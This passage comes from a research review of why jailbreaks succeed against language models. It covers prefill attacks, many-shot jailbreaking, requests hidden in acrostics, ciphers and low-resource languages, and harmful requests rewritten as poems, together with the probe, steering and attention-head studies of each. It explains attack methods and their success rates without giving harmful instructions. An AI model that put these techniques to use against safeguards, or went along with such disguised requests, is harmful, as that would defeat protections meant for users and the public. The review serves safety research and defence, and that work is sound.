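They examined the safety heads more closely with a yes-or-no version of Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task. Removing the safety heads in Llama cut the share of harmful requests that it judged harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, removing them changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, presumably because they push the model towards words of refusal, such as "No". The safety heads therefore seem to help Llama recognize harm and Qwen refuse, so a single contest between continuing and refusing doesn't describe both models equally well.

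The researchers also turned the supposed contest into a defence. At each token they run the model three times, once as it is, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified, and combine the scores that each run gives to the possible next tokens:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

The method raises a token's probability if amplifying the safety heads makes that token more likely than amplifying the continuation heads does. On MaliciousInstruct, this method cut the attack's success rate from 58% to 10% in Llama and from 68% to 7% in Qwen. Using random heads instead left the rates at 53% and 67%. Qwen's accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 72.5% to 61.6%, but a copy of the model trained to imitate the steered outputs recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and stayed as safe.

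These success rates are probably somewhat too high. Deng and colleagues chose the steering strength $\alpha$ using the same requests on which they report results. Their judge, GPT-4, also read only the first 32 tokens of each answer, so it would have missed any later refusal. But the advantage over random heads is too large for either problem to explain.

### Restoring refusal after the opening

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, independent researcher Alex Kwon studied prefill attacks in four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) from three families. A three-word opening cut refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. In brief checks on larger models, refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

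In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. This opening comes after the request, and the model's processing at each point depends only on the text up to that point, so the attack can't change the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. The signal therefore stays high, which is consistent with the competing-goals explanation but doesn't favour it over the others.

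Kwon therefore added the harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at layer 12, at chosen positions in the answer's opening and the 18 tokens after it. Adding it at all of these positions restored refusal for 41% of 100 harmful requests. Adding it at only the first half restored refusal for 42%, but adding it at only the second half did so for 6%, even at double strength, so position matters and not just the total amount added. Adding it at only the opening and the first token after it restored refusal for about 10%.

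The "first half" here is only the opening and about seven more tokens. The direction must be added to the opening, because when Kwon added it only to tokens that the model had written, at most 3% of refusals came back. Part of the effect is unrelated to harm, since random directions of the same size restored refusal for 13% or 14% of requests on average.

A fuller edit worked better. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its answers, once with the attack and once without it, and added the difference between the two averages back during the attack. This restored the refusal rate to 74% on requests not used to compute the difference, while a random change of the same size restored no refusals. Refusals of harmless requests with the same opening rose only from 12% to 18%. So the model still has a state that leads to refusal, and putting it into that state early enough largely undoes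 the attack.

### The same opening in a model without safety training

These edits show where refusal can return, but not how the opening prevents it. The opening might suppress refusal, or the model might just continue the text it is given. To distinguish the two, Kwon blocked attention from the early tokens of the answer to the opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left these figures at 1% and 50%. Blocking attention to the opening from later tokens of the answer had no effect.

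Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no trained refusal to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% when the model could no longer attend to the opening, and stayed at 64% in the control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. Because the base models depended on the opening much as the chat model did, Kwon concludes that the prefill works through ordinary next-token conditioning, in which each token makes a fitting next token more likely, and not mainly by suppressing safety.

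Safety training still makes the chat model fall back on refusal once the opening loses its influence. When the block takes probability away from the harmful continuation, the chat model moves about eight times as much of it to refusal words as the base model does.

The base-model comparison is the best evidence so far on what drives a prefill attack, but it comes from a narrow set of experiments. Kwon ran the full series on only two small models and detected refusals by matching phrases, although a separate measure of harmful content gave consistent results. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content but did not clearly bring back refusals. Nobody has tried the experiment on a frontier model. The comparison also doesn't show whether the opening has an additional effect in chat models, because a cause shared by both models may not be the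 only cause in the chat model.

### What this does to competing objectives

Kwon's result supports the part of the hypothesis that traces the conflict to training. Pretraining teaches a base model to continue text, including harmful openings, and the chat model evidently still does this. The result counts against another claim that people often read into the hypothesis, that helping and refusing compete inside the model as it writes. Most of the evidence suggests that after a strong opening, the model keeps writing and the process of refusing never starts.

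Another of Kwon's experiments supports the same point. When a harmful request was followed by an agreeable opening that promised a poem, the model gave no harmful instructions and almost never refused. A drive to comply with the request should have led the model back to it, but the model followed the opening instead.

There is also some evidence of a real trade-off. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The strength of the harmfulness signal predicted which requests it refused, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72. The prediction is only moderate and the sample is small, but if refusal were simply absent after any opening, the signal should not have predicted refusals at all.

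*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes models as having a latent awareness of safety while they write, which the goal of coherent text often overrides. The paper doesn't test for this conflict. Its method uses a separate, safety-enhanced version of the model to check partial answers, and stops those that look harmful. This may well be a good filter, but it measures awareness in the enhanced model, so it can't show that the model writing the answer detected the harm and continued anyway.

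Because a prefill contains no instruction, none of these experiments tests the other half of Wei and colleagues' hypothesis, that training to follow instructions can override refusal. For attacks that tell the model how to begin, the evidence still comes mostly from their own comparison of eager and neutral openings.

### Hundreds of examples

Many-shot jailbreaking gives the model a pattern to continue instead of an opening. The prompt contains a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed that the attack depends on how many exchanges the dialogue contains. Five never worked on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give malevolent answers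 to a personality questionnaire.

The improvement with length follows a power law. If $n$ is the number of examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

where lower values mean a more effective attack. Suppose that $C$ is 4, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 0. Four examples give a value of 2, sixteen give 1 and sixty-four give 0.5, so the value halves each time the number of examples quadruples. For a single answer, these values correspond to probabilities of about 14%, 37% and 61%.

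Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve, a power law, on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. This suggested that the attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models tend to learn faster from examples, and larger versions of Claude 2.0 also took fewer examples to jailbreak. But a shared curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because Anil and colleagues worked out two different mechanisms, both based on attention heads that copy earlier patterns, and both produced power laws.

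Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety both raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ about the same, even when the training data included the attack itself. In the example above, doubling $C$ to 8 means that the attacker needs 64 examples instead of 16 to reach a value of 1. Such training forces the attacker to use a longer prompt but doesn't prevent the attack. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research, says that fine-tuning only delayed the jailbreak, and reports more success with classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model.

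One such modification, a written warning placed before and after the prompt, cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, while adding demonstrations of refusal cut it only to 54%. The long pattern was still there in full, so it had not made refusal impossible, and a few sentences of warning were enough to trigger refusal again.

### Later tests of the pattern explanation

Two studies from 2025 complicate the account. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained the attack followed by a proper answer. This training flattened the curve, which training had not done in the original study, on which Panickssery had also worked. For prompts that taught the model to insult its user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. Some slope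 remained on one set of harmful questions, where the researchers estimated that an attack would need about 256 examples, or four times as much text as they could fit in.

The new result may differ because the training attacks were longer, with up to 65 examples instead of ten, or because the model was different. The tests used at most 48 examples, so the curve could still turn down later. The fine-tuned model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, although Anil and colleagues had worried that a fix might damage in-context learning in general. That damage would be expected if the vulnerability were inseparable from in-context learning, but the model seems to have learned when not to follow a pattern without losing the ability to do so.

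In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the examples need to be harmful. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful questions. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, as did a single harmless exchange repeated many times and, in Llama 3.1, even meaningless placeholder text. Success depended more on the length of the prompt than on the number of examples in it. As prompts grew longer, the success rate fell for part of the range before rising again, whereas a power law predicts steady improvement.

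A model that copies a pattern of harmful answers shouldn't respond this way to placeholder text, which contains no answers. However, these prompts all began with an instruction that gave the model a secret role. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly refused until the prompt approached its maximum length. This means Kim and colleagues tested how length weakens refusal when another attack is already present. Their results don't show that examples are irrelevant when they are the whole attack. In-context learning remains a reasonable explanation for the original results on Claude 2.0, but a long prompt evidently has other effects too.

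### Two drives, or one that refusal fails to interrupt

In its loosest sense, the competing-objectives explanation is true of every successful jailbreak by definition. A language model always chooses among possible next tokens, and in a successful jailbreak it has chosen those of an answer over those of a refusal. To be more than a restatement of that outcome, the explanation requires two drives that are active at the same time and that researchers can measure without looking at whether the model answered or refused. The alternative is a single drive to continue the text, which refusal sometimes interrupts.

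To test whether refusal is active but outweighed during a successful attack, or never starts, one could remove the safety heads and look only at requests for which the attack already succeeds. Removing the heads should make words of refusal even less likely if refusal is active, and change little if it never started. Deng and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they counted successful attacks rather than measuring how likely words of refusal were. The additional successes after they removed the heads came from requests that Llama had still been refusing under attack, so they show only that the heads contribute to refusal when the attack fails.

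Researchers need to test the continuation heads on harmless text and in a base model. If removing the heads disrupts the continuation of a recipe as much as that of a harmful answer, they contribute to text prediction in general. In that case, there would be no separate mechanism for compliance competing with refusal.

A third experiment would vary the harmfulness of the request and the strength of the opening independently. In the simplest contest, the log-odds of refusal would be

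$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{continue})} = a\,h - b\,s + c$$

where $h$ is the strength of the harmfulness signal, $s$ is the strength of the opening and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. A more harmful request would then always offset a stronger opening to some extent. If refusal instead has to interrupt the answer early or not at all, harmfulness should stop mattering once the opening is strong enough. Kwon's results with the weaker opening look like the first case. Those with the harm direction look more like the second, since halving its strength took restored refusals from 41% to none. But Kwon's models always wrote the most probable token, which makes even a gradual shift in the odds look like a switch, so the experiment would have to record the probabilities themselves.

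## Requests hidden in codes, puzzles and other languages

Attackers can also disguise the harmful request, for example by putting it in a cipher, a word puzzle, computer code or a language that appears rarely in training data. They often describe this as slipping past a filter. Wei and colleagues would call it mismatched generalization, because the model can read the disguised text but safety training never covered it. The disguise works only if the model understands the request well enough to answer it but doesn't recognize that it is harmful. It isn't obvious that a model can do both, and researchers at Anthropic have traced one case in detail.

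### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. They therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLP steps, built from 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognizable concept, such as a place or a request for instructions. The researchers labeled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

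An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each raised or lowered the activity of later features and the probability of the next token. Error terms account for the difference between the substitute model and the real one. The researchers then remove weak links and group features with related meanings. For example, when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph leads from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features lead to "Austin".

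Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features in Claude itself. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't show why information moved from one token to another.

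### A word spelled but not recognized

Lindsey and colleagues first traced how Claude processed a plain question about how to make a bomb. Features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those features then activated others for harmful requests and refusals, which made Claude more likely to begin its answer with "I", the usual first word of its refusals. They suspect that pretraining teaches a model many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features for harmful requests.

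The jailbreak replaced the word "bomb" with a phrase whose initials spell it, and told Claude to put the initials together and explain how to make one, without reasoning first. Claude wrote "BOMB" and a sentence naming some ingredients, then broke off to say that it couldn't give detailed instructions.

The graph suggests that Claude began its answer with the right word without first working out what it was being asked about. Separate groups of features extracted the initials and independently raised the probability of the right output, but Claude did not combine the results into the concept of a bomb before it wrote the word. It also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, for example as "BOMBO", which would be odd if it already represented what the letters meant.

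Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. Two features that seemed related to harmful requests or refusals became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their peak on the plain question. Lindsey and colleagues proposed that Claude now represented a bomb and a request for instructions, but had not yet connected the two. They tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature at the word "BOMB". Features for harmful requests then became active, and Claude could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to at most 6% at the strengths they tried. The successful intervention used ten times the strength that the "make a bomb" feature reached later in the answer, so it shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but not how active it must be to do so under ordinary conditions.

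### Recognition in the middle of a sentence

Claude began its explanation by restating the task. By the time it had written "To make a bomb", its bomb-making features were at roughly 80% of their level when the question was asked plainly. The disguise no longer hid the request, yet the probability of starting a refusal was only about 5%. A few words later, just before the first ingredient, about 30% of continuations still avoided specific instructions. Once Claude named that ingredient, nearly every likely continuation went on with the list until the end of the clause or sentence. At the full stop, features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence, and Claude began the next sentence with "However".

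The researchers tested the role of the sentence boundary by switching off the new-sentence features. With attention patterns held fixed, Claude mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When attention was free to change, Claude kept complying. The boundary therefore seems to help refusal start by changing what the model attends to, and the graph can't trace that change. In a simpler test, asking for an answer without punctuation made the attack somewhat more effective.

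The disguise explains why Claude started to answer, but not why it continued. After the restatement, the attack resembles a prefill attack, except that the model wrote the opening itself. The case also gives some support to the idea of competition, because refusing and continuing both had a measurable probability at the same point. But refusal competed with the completion of a grammatical sentence, and nothing in the trace suggests a separate drive to be helpful.

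Even the first part fits mismatched generalization only loosely, because Claude had decoded the request only as a string of letters when it began to answer. This evidence comes from one prompt on one model, and the jailbreak is fragile. Replacing one word of the puzzle with another that has the same initial made Claude likely to refuse after the restatement. Lindsey and colleagues expect other jailbreaks to use other mechanisms.

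The trace shows why it is too simple to ask whether a model "sees through" a disguise. Three different failures can lead to the same harmful answer:

- **Never represented:** no layer or position carries a signal that distinguishes the request from an innocent one.
- **Represented too late:** the signal appears only after the model has begun to answer, as it did in Claude.
- **Represented but not linked to refusal:** the signal is there before the answer begins, but the refusal signal stays weak.

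### Ciphers that models cannot read

With many ciphers, small models fail at an earlier stage, because they can't read the request. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, rewrote 300 harmful requests in six ways and gave them to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Maddula's automated judge recorded whether the model had understood the request, as well as whether it gave a harmful answer. These are some of the results, in percent of 1,500 responses for each form:

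| Form of the request | Harmful answer | Safe response | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Emoji added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Digits in place of letters, with emoji | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Base64 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

The models gave harmful answers to 343 of the plain requests. When the same requests came in Base64, the models gave no harmful answers and misunderstood 299 of the requests. Mistral 7B, which complied with 91% of the plain requests, gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to an encoded request about hacking a database. A test that treated any answer other than a refusal as a jailbreak would have recorded a success, while one that counted only harmful answers would have recorded an improvement in safety.

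The safe responses are harder to interpret. A model may refuse an encoded request because it has decoded it, or because it refuses anything it can't read. Maddula included no harmless encoded requests, which would have helped distinguish these cases. The judge also labeled responses as misunderstandings more often than a human annotator did, so the figures in the last column may be too high for the digit and Base64 forms.

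An encoded request is a safety risk only if the model can decode it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that none of its models could decode ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could decode Base64, and about a fifth of their responses to 150 encoded requests exceeded the study's threshold for harmfulness.

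### Harm signals in ciphers and code

If the disguise explanation is right, a model that learns to read a cipher should be able to answer ciphered requests while its harmfulness signal stays low. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful conversations in plain text, then applied it to conversations in five ciphers that the model could not read. The probe did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model on the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, reached an AUROC of as much as 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

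In this model, a representation of harm accompanied the ability to decode. That counts against the idea that a model can decode a cipher fluently without representing the harm in the message. However, the probe's input was the whole conversation, including the assistant's side, so it may have detected harm in the answer rather than in the request. If so, the result would be equally consistent with the model recognizing harm too late.

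The signal may also take a partly different form in ciphered text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that probes trained only on plain text were not good enough at detecting harmful ciphered text, and that adding a single family of ciphers to the training data made them much better. A probe may therefore miss a ciphered request even when the model represents its harm, because the signal may lie along a direction the probe never learned.

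This problem affects the best evidence for the disguise explanation, which comes from requests embedded in code. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues trained probes at every layer of five older models, using the last token of each prompt. In Llama-2-7B, the probes separated plain harmful prompts from safe ones with about 99% accuracy from roughly the tenth layer on. But they classified prompts from CodeChameleon, an attack that presents the request as a programming task, as safe at every layer. They classified prompts from some other attacks as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones.

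The model may still represent the harm, although this result alone suggests otherwise. The probes were trained on plainly worded prompts, and they may classify a page of code as safe simply because it resembles neither the harmful nor the harmless ones. Harmfulness is also hard to separate from refusal at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by whether the model refuses.

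*JailbreakScope* also measured an attention head that promotes refusal words. On a scale where plain harmful requests score 1, the head scored 0.48 for CodeChameleon prompts in Llama-2-7B, compared with −0.08 for safe prompts, so the attack prompts still partly activated it. In Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, the refusal head scored 1.00, while the head that promotes agreement was at only half strength. Vicuna therefore did not process the wrapped requests as ordinary programming tasks. These results fit a weakened link between detecting harm and refusing at least as well as they fit the harm being completely hidden from the model.

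The link between detecting harm and refusing can also be weak when requests aren't in code. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a probe at each layer. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

### One refusal direction across languages

Translation hides a request less than a code or puzzle does, because anyone who reads the language can understand it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but little text for training models. Gemma-2-9B complied less often, but its rate still rose from 0.4%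 in English to 56.6% in Yoruba.

The models seem to refuse through largely the same mechanism in each language tested, which is evidence against the idea that safety training in English builds a refusal mechanism only for English. When the researchers found the refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while the models processed requests in the other languages, compliance rose sharply in all of them. Directions found from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and usually brought compliance close to 90% or above. Gemma refused fewer requests in Yoruba, but those refusals also depended largely on the same direction, since removing the English one raised compliance from 57% to 87%.

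If the mechanism is shared, something must fail to activate it. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, and they measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance from the other requests of its own kind and $b$ its average distance from those of the opposite kind. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

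A request scores 0.5 if its average distance is 2 from requests of its own kind and 4 from requests of the other kind. A score near 0 means the two groups overlap.

Llama's average score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. Yoruba scored higher than German, although Llama refused nearly everything in German and almost nothing in Yoruba. The researchers attribute this to how tightly the harmful Yoruba requests cluster, but the score still can't explain why refusal fails in some languages and not others.

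An intervention supports their argument better. They computed the average difference in activations between harmful requests that a model had answered and those it had refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations for answered requests made the model refuse nearly all of them. Adding it to the activations for refused requests made the model answer 20% to 70% of them. Answered and refused requests thus differ largely along a direction that researchers can use to change the outcome, though the experiment doesn't show whether that direction represents harm or refusal.

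### Languages with little training data

Yoruba was the only language in that study with really scarce resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
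| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Here the separation score follows compliance, except for the last two languages, which are close on both measures. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 43% in Tajik and 41% in Bashkir. If the models merely failed to trigger refusal in those two languages, adding the direction should have restored it more fully.

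The directions that Ivanova found from Bashkir and Tajik prompts worked poorly. Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6% and lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, whereas removing a refusal direction should raise compliance. When a model answers nearly all harmful requests in a language, there are few refusals from which to find a direction, so the difference in means may mostly represent topic or vocabulary.

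Ivanova also compared the directions layer by layer. At layer 30, where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The two were most alike at around layers 35 to 40, so the signal in Bashkir might form too late to cause a refusal. This can't be the general explanation, because the Tajik direction matched the English one best at around layers 20 to 25, and refusal in Tajik was no better.

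In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) asked more directly whether models represent the harm. They translated 385 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart of similar structure, into 17 languages and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists. Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of the harmful requests in the tier with the most data and over 70% in the two tiers with the least.

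The researchers trained probes for each language at every layer, on the last token before the answer. In the third tier, which includes Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers on, but the models often complied with harmful requests anyway. In the fourth tier the probes did worse, and for Yoruba and Zulu they performed close to chance in the late layers. The models therefore seem to represent harm in the third tier but link it poorly to refusal, and they seem to barely represent it in parts of the fourth.

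The angle between the directions that encode harm in English and in the other language fits this account, at about 40 to 65 degrees in the highest tier and 85 to 90 in the lowest. A harm signal at right angles to the English one would contribute little to a refusal mechanism that had learned from English. But the link between the harm and refusal signals differed between models. Across languages, a stronger harm signal at the end of the request went with a weaker refusal signal in Llama (a correlation of −0.68) and Aya (−0.79), but with a stronger one in Qwen (+0.53). Ifebi and colleagues also did not try strengthening the harm signal, so their causal account remains untested.

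Their probes may have detected something simpler than harm, because each harmful request differed from its counterpart in only a few words, such as "inciting violence" in place of "encouraging peace". The success rates are also unreliable, because the study counted any answer that was not a refusal, after checking its language and length but not whether it addressed the request. Maddula's results suggest that, in the languages a model handles worst, some of these successes came from the model misunderstanding the request.

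### What happens as models get better at decoding

The success of a disguise depends on two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{decode}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{decode})$$

Suppose a weak model decodes 20% of ciphered requests and complies with half of those, so the attack succeeds 10% of the time. If a stronger model decodes 80% and still complies with half, the attack succeeds 40% of the time, four times as often. If the stronger model complies with only a tenth of what it decodes, the success rate falls to 8%.

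Mismatched generalization predicts that these attacks will become more effective as models become more capable, unless safety training keeps up. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls the remedy "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and rare languages produced less useful answers than their low refusal rates would suggest, but warned that they could become a greater threat as models learned to handle these forms.

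Models have since become much better at decoding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) put science exam questions into 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, and measured how much accuracy each model lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. In transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Poor decoding once limited the harm a ciphered request could do, but that limit has largely gone for the strongest models.

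Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on exam questions, so their results don't show whether the models would have refused harmful ones. The prediction holds less well for harmful requests. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) hid attackers' encrypted instructions in the material given to agents. It found that current models that decoded more of the instructions did not necessarily carry out a larger share of those they had decoded.

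Reasoning before answering could be one cause. A model that works out a cipher in its chain of thought has the request in plain text before it starts its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the attacker had told not to reason, did not have the word in plain text until it had already started answering. If this is right, forbidding the reasoning should make a disguise more effective on a model that can decode without it, and probes at the end of the request should show a weaker harm signal than probes at the end of the reasoning. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor the study of encrypted instructions looked inside the models to check.

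## Requests rewritten in verse or in the past tense

Attacks that rewrite a request in verse or in the past tense have worked on many models. They are meant to change only the form of the request, and unlike a cipher, they usually leave its meaning clear to a human reader.

Attackers were using style to jailbreak ChatGPT in its first weeks. P13 told Inie and colleagues that he had obtained instructions for raising the dead by asking for them as a poem. He asked for the answer in verse, whereas newer attacks put the request itself in verse. Attackers tend to say that an unfamiliar style confuses the model or hides the request from it. Researchers usually cite mismatched generalization, as they do for ciphers, and assume that safety training contained few harmful requests in verse.

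### Poems against 25 models

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models from nine companies. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short metaphorical scene that ends with one explicit instruction. The poems drew harmful answers 62% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call these poems their "top 20", so they may have picked them from a larger set.

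For a larger test, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prose prompts from the AILuminate benchmark into verse, with five of their own poems as style examples. Each tested model received both versions of each prompt once. The average attack success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. It rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's.

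Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote. To check their judgments, five people supplied 2,100 labels for 600 answers, and the researchers report strong agreement without giving a figure. All three judge models were also among the 25 models tested, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. The judge models counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some of the successful attacks may have produced little of use to an attacker. These weaknesses could change the measured rates, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

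It is less certain that verse alone caused the increase. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, includes the instructions given to DeepSeek-R1 for converting the benchmark into verse. The instructions were to mask the request and to ask for practical guidance, so some poems may ask for more than the original prompts did. On this set, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 46.9% of the poems and 10.4% of the prose prompts. The researchers also used 20 pairs of poems and prose prompts for calibration, and labelled the answers to those by hand. On these pairs, the model gave unsafe answers to seven poems and six prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to show that verse has no effect, but the contrast suggests that the automatic rewriting contributed to the increase in ways other than changing prose to verse.

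Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often refused more, and suggested that these models may fail to decode the metaphors. The GPT-5 family fits this explanation. Prompts converted into verse succeeded 1.5% of the time against nano, 3.7% against mini and 6.1% against the full model. But OpenAI's open models show the reverse, with success rates of 23.3% for gpt-oss-20b and 8.9% for the larger gpt-oss-120b, and the rates for three Gemini models of different sizes are within two percentage points of each other. Differences in how well models read poetry therefore don't explain much of the variation.

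### What attention shows in Qwen3-14B

Sorokoletova and colleagues first tried to find out which features of a poem help a jailbreak succeed. For each device, such as rhyme or alliteration, they took 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, removed the device from poems that had worked and added it to prose that the model had refused. Adding or removing a single device changed the outcome about 16% of the time. Removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 of 30 poems that had worked, and adding it made 7 of 30 refused prose prompts succeed.

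In all seven of those cases, however, the writer had to replace an explicit harmful word with a milder one to make the poem rhyme. The researchers therefore tested the effect of vocabulary. Outcomes changed when they moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems, but not when they substituted fairly neutral terms. They concluded that these attacks work by combining accumulated irregularities of style with the absence of words that models have learned to refuse, and that no single device is responsible.

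With the model's reasoning mode off, they then measured how much the first 50 tokens of each answer attended to six kinds of token in the prompt, including figurative language, the harmful instruction and punctuation. They averaged the results within each combination of three stretches of the answer and four groups of layers, which gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers per prompt.

A probe trained on these 72 numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the answer was unsafe reached only 67.3% within prose, where guessing would score 50%, and 65.8% within verse, where guessing would score 53%. When the researchers plotted the prompts by the same numbers, the poems formed a tight cluster and the prose prompts spread widely, but prompts with safe and unsafe answers overlapped heavily.

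Successful poems differ from prose but not from refused poems, which rules out the explanation that they work because the model fails to notice they are poems. The probe's high accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and attention has to spread over more tokens in a longer text. The probe's best clues were punctuation and function words such as articles and prepositions, so it may have detected layout and length more than literary qualities.

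The study doesn't directly measure whether the model detects the harm in a poem, which is different from detecting that the text is a poem. Its features are also coarse. A model that is going to refuse has usually begun to do so by the fiftieth token, yet even then the probes identified the outcome only about two thirds of the time. Averaging may have removed the relevant signal, or the signal may lie outside attention, in the MLP steps or the residual stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* describes a way to look for it there.

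This 2026 paper measures how much information about harm each attention or MLP update carries and how much it strengthens the evidence of refusal in the residual stream.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also changed only the text of the prompts, not the activations. The obvious next step is to measure the harmfulness signal at the end of a poem, which would show whether the milder vocabulary hides the request's harmfulness from the model.

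### Questions about the past

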